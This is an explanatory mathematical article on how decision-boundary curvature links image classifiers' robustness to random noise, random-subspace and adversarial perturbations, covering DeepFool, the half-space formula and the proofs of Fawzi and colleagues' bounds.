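# How decision-boundary curvature links random-noise and adversarial robustness

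## Random, semi-random and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cauliflower" or "artichoke". Its robustness is how much a picture can change before the label does. For a trained neural network, this depends heavily on how the change is chosen. With random noise, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, the network usually keeps its answer until the noise is strong enough for a person to notice. An adversarial perturbation is instead computed from the network itself, by searching for the smallest change that alters the label, and is often too faint to see.

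The geometry of the decision boundary connects random-noise and adversarial robustness. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces between them may be nearly flat or curved. Where the surfaces are nearly flat, an image's distance to the nearest one and its number of pixels roughly determine how much random noise it takes to change the label. Where they curve a lot, an estimate based on these two quantities can be too high or too low.

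### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A classifier receives a picture as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so each picture is a point in the d-dimensional space ℝᵈ. Images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels and a single channel, so d = 784. Networks trained on ImageNet often take colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, for which d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528.

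The classifier is a function f that turns such a point x into L scores, one per class. The label k̂(x) is the class k with the highest score f_k(x). The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie, so a picture has to reach it before its label can change. The pairwise boundary between classes i and j is the set of points where f_i(x) = f_j(x), whatever the other scores are. Only the parts of it where i and j have the two highest scores belong to the decision boundary. This difference matters for curvature because two flat pairwise boundaries can meet at an angle, giving the decision boundary a sharp crease.

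A perturbation r is a list of d numbers to add to the picture. Its ℓ2 length is its Euclidean length, ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²). In high dimensions, a long vector can consist of small changes. For example, adding one grey level (out of 255) to every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph makes a perturbation of length 388. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019) acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, that imperceptibility is extremely hard to define mathematically, and that the usual practice of limiting a perturbation's norm is a proxy for it.

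At any point p where the boundary is smooth, it has a tangent plane, the flat (d − 1)-dimensional surface that best approximates the boundary near p. The normal is the direction perpendicular to that plane. On the pairwise boundary of i and j, it is the direction of the gradient of f_i − f_j, along which the difference between the two scores changes fastest. If the scores are linear functions of the pixels, the pairwise boundary is flat and coincides with its tangent plane. A network's boundary bends away from the tangent plane with distance from p, and curvature measures how quickly it bends.

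### One cauliflower, three perturbations

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows a photograph that VGG-F, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labels "cauliflower". It also shows three versions of the photograph, each altered in a different way, that VGG-F labels "artichoke".

One version of the photograph adds noise in a single random direction until the label changes, and this noise is plainly visible. Another adds the smallest label-changing combination of ten random directions, which is much fainter. The last adds the adversarial perturbation, the smallest label-changing one found with no restriction on direction, and looks the same as the original. If the boundary near the photograph is close to flat, the random perturbation should be around √d ≈ 400 times as long as the adversarial one, and the ten-direction perturbation around 125 times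 as long. The visible order agrees with these ratios, but one photograph cannot test them.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported the contrast between random and adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel (an ℓ2 length of about 1.7) reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 (an ℓ2 length of about 28) left 51% of the digits correctly labelled, although a person could hardly read them. Noise of standard deviation 0.06, about as strong as the adversarial perturbations, had almost no effect on three small networks, which misclassified 2.2% to 2.6% of test digits with the noise and 2.0% to 2.1% without it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports a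 similar contrast, with random perturbations five times as long as a known adversarial one typically changing the outcome for fewer than 5% of images.

### The three distances

To compare the perturbations one needs exact definitions. Take a picture x₀ with label k̂(x₀). The adversarial distance is

r* = min ‖r‖₂ over all r in ℝᵈ such that k̂(x₀ + r) ≠ k̂(x₀).

Fawzi and colleagues count a point exactly on the decision boundary as having changed its label. Without this convention there would be no smallest perturbation, because a point past the boundary could always be moved closer to it. A perturbation r therefore changes the label if some other class k has a score f_k(x₀ + r) at least as large as the original class's score, and the length of r* is the distance from the picture to the boundary.

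The perturbation that attains this minimum is normal to the boundary at the point nearest x₀. A ball of radius r* around x₀ touches the boundary there without crossing it, so if the boundary is smooth at that point, the two share a tangent plane, and the line from x₀ to the point is perpendicular to that plane. This holds for ℓ2 length but not for other ways of measuring size. One adversarial perturbation therefore gives the boundary's position and orientation at a single point, but not how the boundary curves around it.

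For the random-noise distance, draw a vector v of length 1 with every direction equally likely. The distance is

min |t| over all numbers t such that k̂(x₀ + tv) ≠ k̂(x₀).

Since t may be negative, the definition covers both directions along the line. Unlike r*, this distance depends on the random draw, so theorems about it hold with high probability instead of always. It can also be infinite. For example, if the only other class nearby occupies a small ball beside the image, r* may be tiny, but nearly every random line will miss the ball.

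This distance is closely related to the more familiar noise test, which adds Gaussian noise to many pictures and counts the errors. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a uniformly random direction, and when d is large its length is almost always close to σ√d, so the test moves each picture about a fixed length in one direction along a random line. If the label changes, the random-noise distance along that line is at most the length added. The distance may also be that short when the label stays the same, because the boundary might be closer in the opposite direction.

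The semi-random distance lies between the other two. Draw m vectors independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and let S be their span, the set of all their combinations. Then

r*(S) = min ‖r‖₂ over all r in S such that k̂(x₀ + r) ≠ k̂(x₀).

The subspace S is random, but the perturbation within it is worst-case. When m = 1, S consists of the multiples tv of a single random unit vector v. Since tv has length |t|, the definition becomes that of the random-noise distance. When m = d, the d random vectors span ℝᵈ with probability 1, so r*(S) = r*. Adding a random vector to the subspace keeps every perturbation that was already available, so the smallest one that changes the label can only shrink or stay the same. The semi-random distance therefore goes down from the random-noise distance to the adversarial distance as m grows from 1 to d.

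Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. This would explain why classifiers withstand random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. A flat boundary passing close to the image would also explain it, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space runs almost parallel to any given plane and takes a long way to reach it. The two explanations predict different results for semi-random perturbations, which are confined to a random subspace of, say, one hundredth of the dimensions. A subspace that small would usually miss isolated pockets but would cross a flat boundary at a moderate and predictable distance. Moosavi Dezfooli makes this argument and takes the existence of small semi-random perturbations as strong evidence that adversarial examples are plentiful around an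 image.

The definitions do not require the perturbed picture to keep its pixel values within the fixed limits of a real picture. Szegedy and colleagues imposed this constraint, but Fawzi and colleagues do not. It rarely matters for adversarial changes, but it may matter for random noise. Moosavi Dezfooli multiplies r* by √d to get a random-noise distance of about 20,000 for most ImageNet pictures. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of some 50 grey levels in every value, enough to push many dark and bright pixels out of range. The corresponding adversarial change averages about an eighth of a grey level.

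### How the distances are measured

The random-noise distance is easy to compute because the search runs along a single line. One evaluates the classifier at growing distances in both directions from the image until the label changes. The boundary then lies between the last unchanged point and the first changed one. Bisection tests the midpoint of this interval and keeps the half whose endpoints have different labels. Twenty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a million. The procedure needs only the classifier's labels. If the steps in the outward search are too long, they can skip a thin region of another class, and bisection will then find a crossing farther out.

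Such a search over all directions is impossible when d is 150,528. Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to trade off the size of the perturbation against the network's loss for a chosen wrong label, which was slow and needed many runs. The standard tool in the work on boundary geometry is DeepFool, a faster algorithm by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). It builds on the linear case, which has an exact answer. For a two-class linear classifier with score f(x) = wᵀx + b, whose label changes where f changes sign, the distance to the boundary is |f(x₀)|/‖w‖₂. The smallest perturbation is −f(x₀)w/‖w‖₂², which projects the image orthogonally onto the boundary. For a network, DeepFool replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current point, computes the distance to the approximate boundary with every other class, and steps to the nearest one. It repeats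 this from the new point until the label changes. It then estimates the smallest perturbation as the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02 to push the image across the boundary. On the networks they tested, this usually took fewer than three rounds.

The result is an upper estimate of r*. Any perturbation that changes the label is at least as long as the shortest one, and DeepFool always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it can reach a boundary point that is not the closest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes it as a heuristic. On a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length, against 2.4% for the optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for the fast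 gradient sign method, which takes a single step. On one MNIST network the three figures were 20%, 25% and 100%. DeepFool therefore found shorter perturbations than the other two methods, but these comparisons cannot show how far its figures lie above the true minimum.

For semi-random distances, Fawzi and colleagues used a method similar to DeepFool that stays inside the subspace S. According to Moosavi Dezfooli's thesis, each iteration projects the gradients onto S and computes the step from the projections. With m = 1 this is Newton's method along the random line. It converges quickly when the scores are close to linear, but it can jump far off target where the gap between them changes slowly, so bisection is safer there.

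These errors matter because every test of the link between noise and adversarial robustness has to divide one distance by another. If DeepFool overshoots r*, the measured ratio of semi-random to adversarial distance is too small; if the search in the subspace overshoots, the ratio is too large. The errors would cancel if they were proportionally equal, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that they are.

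## Why random noise must be about √d times longer when the boundary is flat

A linear classifier's pairwise boundaries are planes, so exact formulas give its random-noise, semi-random and adversarial distances. The ratio of the random-noise distance to the adversarial distance depends on the angle at which a random direction meets a plane. It is about √d because a random direction is usually nearly parallel to the plane.

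### The distance along one random line

Consider a linear classifier with two classes, whose boundary is a single plane of d − 1 dimensions, and a picture x₀ at distance r* from it. Let n be the vector of length 1 that points from x₀ straight towards the plane. A move of length t along a unit vector v brings the picture t·cos θ closer to the plane, where θ is the angle between v and n. The label changes once this gain equals r*, so t = r*/cos θ. If cos θ is negative, t is negative too, and the picture has to move backwards along the line, which the definition of the random-noise distance permits. That distance is therefore

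r* / |cos θ|.

In two dimensions, half of all lines make an angle of less than 45° with n, so the median distance is 1.41 r*. In three dimensions, the median is 2 r*. For general d, we can choose coordinates in which n is the first axis without changing the probabilities, because every direction of v is equally likely. Then cos θ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Therefore |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, and the typical distance is about √d·r*.

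For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, d = 150,528 and √d ≈ 388. A direction with |cos θ| = 1/388 makes an angle of only 0.15° with the plane, so moving the image 388 units in that direction brings it one unit closer to the plane.

We can also find the full distribution of the distance. *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2003) constructs a random unit vector by drawing d independent numbers from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector. When d is large, this length is almost exactly √d, so √d·cos θ behaves like a standard normal number Z, and the random-noise distance is close to √d·r*/|Z|. Since |Z| is above 0.674 half of the time, the median distance is about √d·r*/0.674, or 1.48·√d·r*. This is roughly 575 r* for the colour photograph and 42 r* for an MNIST digit.

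### Why the mean is infinite

The random-noise distance varies widely from one random line to the next. For 90% of lines it lies between 0.51 and 16 times √d·r*, with 5% below this range and 5% above it. For the colour photograph the range runs from about 200 r* to 6,200 r*. Moosavi Dezfooli's figures imply that r* is about 50 for most ImageNet pictures, which puts the upper end at around 300,000. That is about three times the greatest possible distance between two pictures with 8-bit pixel values.

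The long distances come from lines almost parallel to the plane, for which |Z| is close to zero. The chance that |Z| is below a small number z is about 0.8z, so the chance that the distance exceeds s·√d·r* is about 0.8/s when s is large. The distance is more than 10 times √d·r* for about 8% of lines, and more than 100 times for about 0.8%. Distances between 10 and 100 times √d·r* add about 1.8·√d·r* to the mean. Each further factor of ten adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

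An experiment samples a finite number of lines, so its average distance to the boundary is finite but nearly meaningless. The average tends to grow by about 1.8·√d·r* with each tenfold increase in the number of lines, and one line nearly parallel to the boundary can dominate it. The median has neither problem, so comparisons along single random lines should use medians.

### The half-space formula

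When the usual noise test adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, only the component of the noise along n matters for a flat boundary. This component is a weighted sum of d independent normal numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is itself a normal number with standard deviation σ, whatever d is. The label changes when the component is at least r*, which happens with probability

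Φ(−r*/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The points beyond the plane form a half-space, which gives the formula its name. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state it the other way round, as r* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate under noise. A linear classifier's error rate at one noise level therefore determines its adversarial distance.

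This formula does not include the number of dimensions, d, which affects only the length of the noise, about σ√d. In an example from Ford and colleagues, a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, the typical noise vector would have length 0.17, shorter than that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, its length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

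The half-space formula agrees with the median found above. At σ = 1.48 r*, the noise is as long as the median random-noise distance, and the formula gives an error rate of Φ(−0.674) = 25%. This is because half of all random lines meet the plane within that distance, and on half of those the noise points away from the plane. If a two-class linear classifier labels a picture correctly, its error rate on noisy copies of that picture stays below 50%, however strong the noise.

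The error rate falls quickly as σ drops below r*. At σ = r*, where the noise has length √d·r*, the label changes in 16% of cases. At σ = r*/3, it changes in 0.13%. A classifier can therefore appear almost perfectly robust to noise more than a hundred times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

### What the 2015 analysis had shown

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already proved a √d gap for linear classifiers with two classes. They measured random noise differently. Around each picture they took the largest sphere on which at most a fraction ε of the points get a different label, and called its radius the robustness to random noise. For ε below 1/12, they showed that this radius, averaged over the data, lies between

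√d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε)

times the average adversarial distance. At ε = 0.01 the two factors are 0.31·√d and 1.07·√d. By the half-space formula the true value in high dimensions is √d/2.33, or 0.43·√d.

The proof uses the area of a spherical cap. The plane cuts a cap off the sphere of radius η around the picture, and the points in the cap have a changed label. On a sphere of radius 1, the points at least τ = r*/η above the centre in a given direction make up at most 2·exp(−τ²d/2) of the surface. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for η gives the lower factor, and a lower bound on the cap's share of the surface, (1 − τ²)ᵈ/12, gives the upper one. Because the definition fixes an error rate instead of following a single line, each picture has a finite radius, and the average over pictures makes sense.

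They also tested support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, either directly in pixel space or after a nonlinear transformation. They scaled all pictures to length 1 and set ε to 0.01. For a linear SVM that distinguished the digits 4 and 5, the random-noise radius averaged 0.97 and the adversarial distance 0.08. The ratio is 12, which matches the half-space value for d = 784 (0.43 × 28). For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.94 and 0.04, a ratio of about 24, which also matches the half-space value. The agreement on CIFAR-10 is partly luck, because the published adversarial distances have only one or two significant digits.

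SVMs with quadratic and cubic boundaries had similar ratios of 11 and 10 on the digits and about 24 and 22 on the photographs. The 2015 theorem on noise does not apply to these curved boundaries, but the results were an early hint that moderate curvature might leave the √d factor almost intact. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard reported no noise figures for SVMs with a radial basis function, because such a classifier can confine one class to small regions, which can make the radius infinite.

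The rest of their analysis concerns r* itself. They proved that a linear classifier which makes few errors can't have a large adversarial distance if the averages of the two classes are close together. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and a plane through the origin, the average adversarial distance is at most

½‖mean of class 1 − mean of class 2‖₂ + 2MR,

where R is the classifier's error rate and M bounds the length of the pictures. The bound holds however one trains the classifier.

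A toy problem shows how this limit combines with the √d factor. Each picture has √d by √d pixels and contains one line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier can't detect the line's orientation, but it can sort the pictures without error by adding up their pixel values. Its adversarial distance is √d·a, the largest that any error-free linear classifier can have here. If a = 0.1/√d, this distance is 0.1 at every picture size, while the random-noise radius grows with √d and is at least 15 times the adversarial distance at d = 2,500.

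For quadratic classifiers, whose score is xᵀAx for a symmetric matrix A, the corresponding limit depends on how far apart the classes are in their second moments, the averages of products of two pixel values. These can differ a lot even if the class means are almost equal. On line pictures of 2 by 2 pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, the score

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄

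separates vertical from horizontal lines perfectly. Its adversarial distance is 0.71 for any a, against 0.1 for the linear classifier at a = 0.05. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard concluded that adversarial fragility comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In this example the gain has little to do with curvature. The score factorises into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃), so the boundary consists of two planes that cross at right angles, and it is flat everywhere except at the crease.

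Their theorem on noise covers only linear classifiers with two classes and noise spread evenly over all directions. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues generalised it to random subspaces, several classes and curved boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended it to other kinds of noise.

### From a random line to a random subspace

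Suppose the perturbation can be any vector in a random m-dimensional subspace S. The direction in S that approaches the plane fastest is the projection of n onto S. The length c of this projection is the cosine of the angle between n and S, so the smallest perturbation in S that reaches the plane has length r*/c. For m = 1, this is the earlier formula r*/|cos θ|.

To find c, one can fix the subspace and let the vector vary. The shadow of a fixed vector on a random subspace has the same length distribution as the shadow of a random unit vector on a fixed subspace. Take the fixed subspace to be the first m coordinates. The squared length of the shadow is then the sum of the first m squared coordinates, each of which averages 1/d, so it averages m/d. The shadow has length about √(m/d), and the semi-random distance is about

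√(d/m)·r*.

For the colour photograph and m = 10, the factor is √15,053, or about 123. The median is 127, and the mean, which is finite once m is at least 2, is about 133.

An attacker can do better than with a single line by choosing how to combine the m random vectors. Each vector has a cosine of about ±1/√d with n, and in high dimensions the vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. If the attacker weights each vector by its cosine with n, their contributions towards the plane add up instead of partly cancelling, and the sum has a cosine of about √(m/d) with n.

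If m is 1% of d, the cosine is √0.01 = 0.1, and the distance falls to 10 r*. For the colour photograph, this takes 1,505 random directions, compared with a median distance of 575 r* along a single random line. An adversarial change to an ImageNet picture averages about an eighth of a grey level per value, so a change restricted to the 1% subspace averages a little over one grey level. Fawzi and colleagues remark that a change of this relative size might still be imperceptible in complex visual tasks. Each added dimension reduces the distance by less than the one before, because halving the distance takes four times as many directions. The subspace must grow from 1% to 25% of all dimensions to reduce the distance from 10 r* to 2 r*.

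### Theorem 1 and its proof

The √(d/m) estimate describes a typical subspace. Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues limits how far a random subspace is likely to stray from it. For a linear classifier with L classes, a random m-dimensional subspace S and any δ > 0,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r* ≤ r*(S) ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r*

with probability at least 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m),

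ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

Neither ζ₁ nor ζ₂ depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. They reappear in the bound for curved boundaries.

The proof starts with two classes, for which r*/r*(S) is exactly the length of the shadow of n. What remains is to show that the shadow is rarely much longer or shorter than √(m/d). The tool is the lemma that Dasgupta and Gupta prove on the way to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, by which one can map a large set of points into far fewer dimensions and nearly preserve all the distances between them. Write the squared length of the shadow as β·m/d. For any β < 1, the chance that the squared length is at or below this value is at most

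exp((m/2)(1 − β + ln β)),

and for any β > 1 the same expression bounds the chance that it is at or above it.

Dasgupta and Gupta prove the lemma by building the random unit vector from independent normal numbers. The shadow is too short when a certain inequality between weighted sums of the squares of these numbers holds. To bound the probability of this, they multiply by a positive number t, take the exponential, and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its mean. The mean has a closed form because the normal numbers are independent, and the t that minimizes it gives the bound. The same method bounds the probability that the shadow is too long.

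The last step is to choose β so that the bound is at most δ, which requires β·exp(1 − β) ≤ δ^(2/m). For a shadow that is too short, β = δ^(2/m)/e works and is the better choice for small m. This β stays below 1/e, so for large m Fawzi and colleagues use β = 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m))), which approaches 1. The larger of the two is the denominator of ζ₂. For a shadow that is too long, they use β = 1 + 2z + 2z² with z = √(ln(1/δ)/m). It satisfies the condition because 1 + 2z + 2z² is the start of the series for exp(2z), so its logarithm is at most 2z. This β is the denominator of ζ₁, since a long shadow means a short distance.

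Each side of the theorem's range fails with probability at most δ. For two classes and d = 150,528, the table compares this range at δ = 0.05 with the exact one, which follows from the distribution of a sum of m squared normal variables. Both ranges are in multiples of √(d/m)·r*.

| m | √(d/m) | Range from Theorem 1 | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 0.31 to 33 | 0.51 to 16 |
| 10 | 123 | 0.61 to 2.2 | 0.74 to 1.6 |
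| 250 | 24.5 | 0.90 to 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| 1,505 | 10 | 0.96 to 1.05 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

At m = 1, the theorem's upper end is about twice the exact one because the lemma overestimates the chance of a very short projection by a factor of about two. But most of the range's width comes from real differences between random lines, so no better proof could remove it. When the subspace has a few hundred dimensions, these differences nearly average out, and √(d/m)·r* is an accurate prediction for almost every random subspace.

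With more than two classes, there is a pairwise boundary with each competing class. The upper bound depends only on the nearest boundary, which is at distance r*. A perturbation in S that reaches this boundary has already changed the label, so r*(S) can't be longer than that perturbation. The lower bound depends on all the classes, because the shortest perturbation in S may lead to a class whose boundary is not the nearest one overall. Every pairwise boundary must therefore be far enough away within S, and the probabilities of failure add up. Fawzi and colleagues count L possible failures for the lower bound and one for the upper, each with probability 2δ, which gives 2(L + 1)δ.

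Competing classes can shorten the random-noise distance considerably. Suppose 999 of them have boundaries at distance r* from the picture, in mutually perpendicular directions. A random line then has 999 chances to hit a boundary early, and the median distance falls from 1.48·√d·r* to about 0.3·√d·r*.

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the theorem's probability is positive only if δ is below 0.0005, and a 90% guarantee needs δ ≈ 0.00005. At m = 1 this raises the upper end of the range to about 33,000·√d·r*, which is too large to be useful, because the theorem uses the same δ for both bounds. The upper bound needs no sum over classes, so it can keep δ = 0.05 while the lower bound uses the smaller value. The range is then 0.19 to 33 times √d·r*, still with 90% probability. At m = 1,505 the range is narrow even with the single small δ, and the semi-random distance lies between 9.2 r* and 10.9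 r*.

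## The bound for curved boundaries and its proof

Theorem 1 applies only to flat boundaries, but a neural network's boundary is curved. In a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a random line typically runs several hundred times r* before it meets a flat boundary. Over that distance, a boundary that is nearly flat at the scale of r* can curve around the image, or curve away so that the line never meets it. Fawzi and colleagues extended the √(d/m) rule to curved boundaries by assuming a limit on their curvature. Their Theorem 2 covers two classes, and their Corollary 1 covers any number.

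### Inscribed-ball curvature

The curvature of a circle is one over its radius, so smaller circles bend more sharply. The curvature of any other smooth plane curve at a point is that of the circle that fits the curve most closely there. To measure the curvature of a surface at a point p, one can cut the surface with a plane that contains the normal at p and take the curvature of the resulting curve at p. Turning the plane around the normal gives a curvature for every direction, and the largest and smallest of these are principal curvatures.

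These numbers describe the surface close to p. They put no limit on its shape 400 r* away, where a random line would meet it. Fawzi and colleagues therefore defined a curvature that depends on the whole boundary. Take the pairwise boundary of classes i and j. It separates the region R_i, where f_i is larger than f_j, from the region R_j, where f_j is larger. At a boundary point p, find the largest ball that lies entirely in R_i and touches the boundary at p. Then find the largest such ball in R_j, and let q(p) be the smaller of the two radii. The inscribed-ball curvature is

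κ = 1 / (smallest value of q(p) over all boundary points p).

If the boundary is a plane, balls of any size fit against either side, so the radius is infinite and κ = 0. If the boundary is a sphere of radius R, balls of any size fit against the outside, but the largest ball that fits inside has radius R, so κ = 1/R.

Two separate spheres of radius R also have κ = 1/R, but only if the gap between them is at least 2R, because a ball wedged between them has a radius of half the gap. If they move closer than that, κ rises even though neither sphere changes shape. The reach of a surface is a closely related radius. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (2017) shows that the reach is determined either by a "bottleneck", a narrow passage like this one, or by an area of high curvature. *Lower bounds for the reach and applications* (2025) explains that the reach can't exceed the smallest radius of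 curvature anywhere on the surface. Similarly, κ is at least as large as the absolute value of every principal curvature and can be much larger.

For example, suppose class j fills the space between two parallel planes that are 1 unit apart. All principal curvatures are zero, but the largest ball between the planes has radius 1/2, so κ = 2. An image that moves into this slab from outside meets the nearer plane first, so the flat formula gives its random-noise distance exactly. The flat prediction can therefore hold even when κ is large.

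Fawzi and colleagues measure κ for each pair of classes because the full decision boundary has creases where three classes meet, even with a linear classifier. On the side of a crease where the angle is less than 180°, no ball can touch the crease without crossing the boundary, so q(p) = 0 there and κ is infinite. When only two classes are compared, a linear classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, so κ = 0.

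The definition also assumes that the pairwise boundaries are smooth. In networks built from rectified linear units, these boundaries themselves have creases, so κ is infinite and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. One of the paper's reviewers asked how anyone could know the curvature of a general classifier's boundary. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that κ is difficult to approximate in high dimensions.

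### Theorem 2 and Corollary 1

Write r_k for the distance from the image to its boundary with class k, ignoring all other classes, and r_k(S) for the length of the smallest perturbation in the random subspace S that reaches this boundary. The adversarial distance r* is the smallest of the r_k. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ are those of Theorem 1. Theorem 2 requires that

κ·r_k ≤ 0.2·m / (ζ₂·d).

To shorten the result, let E = κ·r_k·ζ₂·d/m. The requirement is then E ≤ 0.2. If it holds, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

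(1 − 0.625·E) · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ r_k(S)/r_k ≤ (1 + 2.25·E) · √ζ₂ · √(d/m).

The product κ·r_k is the ratio of the image's distance from the boundary to the radius of the inscribed ball, so rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 doesn't change it. If κ = 0, then E = 0 and the range is the same as in Theorem 1. At the limit E = 0.2, the lower end is multiplied by 0.875 and the upper end by 1.45.

For the colour photograph with m = 1,505 and δ = 0.05, a flat boundary gives a semi-random distance between 9.6 r* and 10.5 r*. With the largest curvature the condition allows, the range widens to between 8.4 r* and 15.2 r*. With a tenth of that curvature, it is 9.4 r* to 11 r*.

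With many classes, there is a complication. A class that shares no boundary with the image's own class has an infinite r_k, so it can never satisfy the condition. Fawzi and colleagues exclude every class for which

r_k ≥ 1.45 · √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r*.

This costs nothing. No perturbation shorter than r_k can reach class k, whatever its direction, and a shorter perturbation in S already reaches the nearest class if the upper bound holds for that class. Corollary 1 requires the curvature condition only for the classes that remain. It then states that, with probability at least 1 − 4(L + 2)δ,

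0.875 · √ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r* ≤ r*(S) ≤ 1.45 · √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r*.

Each remaining class must satisfy the condition with its own distance r_k, so the largest κ allowed for a boundary ten times as far away as the nearest one is a tenth of the largest κ allowed for the nearest.

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a 90% guarantee requires δ ≈ 0.000025. With this δ and m = 1,505, the corollary excludes classes farther away than about 16 r* and requires κ·r_k to be below 0.0017 for the rest. Under these conditions, it bounds the semi-random distance between 8 r* and 16 r*.

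### The proof

The proof reduces the problem to a circle and a straight line in a plane. Let x* be the boundary point nearest the image, r = r_k the distance to it, and R = 1/κ.

**Upper bound.** By the definition of κ, a ball of radius R fits inside class k's region and touches the boundary at x*. Any perturbation that reaches this ball also reaches class k, so r_k(S) can't be longer than the shortest perturbation in S that reaches the ball. It is therefore enough to prove the bound when class k's region is just the ball.

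Let u be the shortest perturbation in S that reaches the tangent plane at x*. Theorem 1 bounds the length of u. The line from the image to x* meets the boundary at a right angle, so it passes through the ball's centre when extended. The two-dimensional plane containing u and this line therefore cuts the ball in a circle of the full radius R, and cuts the tangent plane in a straight line that touches the circle at x*.

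Let θ be the angle between u and the line to x*. The centre of the circle is at distance R + r from the image. A step of length t along u moves the image t·cos θ towards the tangent line and t·sin θ sideways, so it reaches the circle when

t²·sin²θ + (R + r − t·cos θ)² = R².

The paper's appendix prints sin θ instead of sin²θ here (equation 34) and again in the matching equation for the lower bound (equation 43). The slip does no harm, because the solutions printed further on agree with sin²θ. For the upper bound, the relevant solution is

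t = (R + r)·cos θ − √((R + r)²·cos²θ − 2Rr − r²).

The straight line would be at t₀ = r/cos θ. If the step is too oblique, the expression under the root is negative and the ray misses the circle altogether. When R is much larger than r, this happens once tan²θ exceeds about R/(2r). Lemma 4 of the paper stays clear of this case by assuming that tan²θ ≤ 0.2·R/r, and concludes that

t/t₀ − 1 ≤ 2.25 · (r/R) · tan²θ.

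For two classes, Theorem 1 gives 1/cos²θ ≤ ζ₂·d/m with high probability. Since tan²θ < 1/cos²θ, the same bound holds for tan²θ. The condition of Theorem 2 is equivalent to ζ₂·d/m ≤ 0.2·R/r, so the lemma applies. Replacing tan²θ with ζ₂·d/m gives the factor 1 + 2.25·E.

**Lower bound.** Another ball of radius R fits inside the region of the image's own class and also touches the boundary at x*. The condition makes r much smaller than R, so the image lies inside this ball, between its centre and x*. Class k can't win before the perturbation leaves the ball. The worst case is now that everything outside the ball belongs to class k. The centre lies behind the image at distance R − r, and a step of length t reaches the circle when

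t²·sin²θ + (R − r + t·cos θ)² = R².

Every ray leaves the ball eventually, so Lemma 4 needs no limit on the angle here. It gives

t/t₀ − 1 ≥ −0.625 · (r/R) · tan²θ.

To use Theorem 1 again, Fawzi and colleagues must show that the shortest path out of the ball within S has the same direction as the shortest path to the tangent plane within S. They prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but it also follows from a short argument. A step of fixed length in S takes the image farthest from the ball's centre if it points along the projection onto S of the line from the centre to the image. That line is the normal at x*, so its projection is also the direction in S that approaches the tangent plane fastest.

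Each half of the proof fails with probability at most 2δ. Adding these gives at most 4δ, so the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. Because both halves concern the same subspace and tangent plane, they succeed or fail together, and the theorem would also hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The constants 2.25 and 0.625 could also be smaller. They are upper bounds on 1 + r/R + r²/(4R²) and 1/2 + r²/(8R²), found by setting r/R to 1. The theorem's condition keeps r/R at or below 0.2, so 1.21 and 0.505 would be enough. The factors in Corollary 1 would then improve from 0.875 and 1.45 to 0.90 and 1.24.

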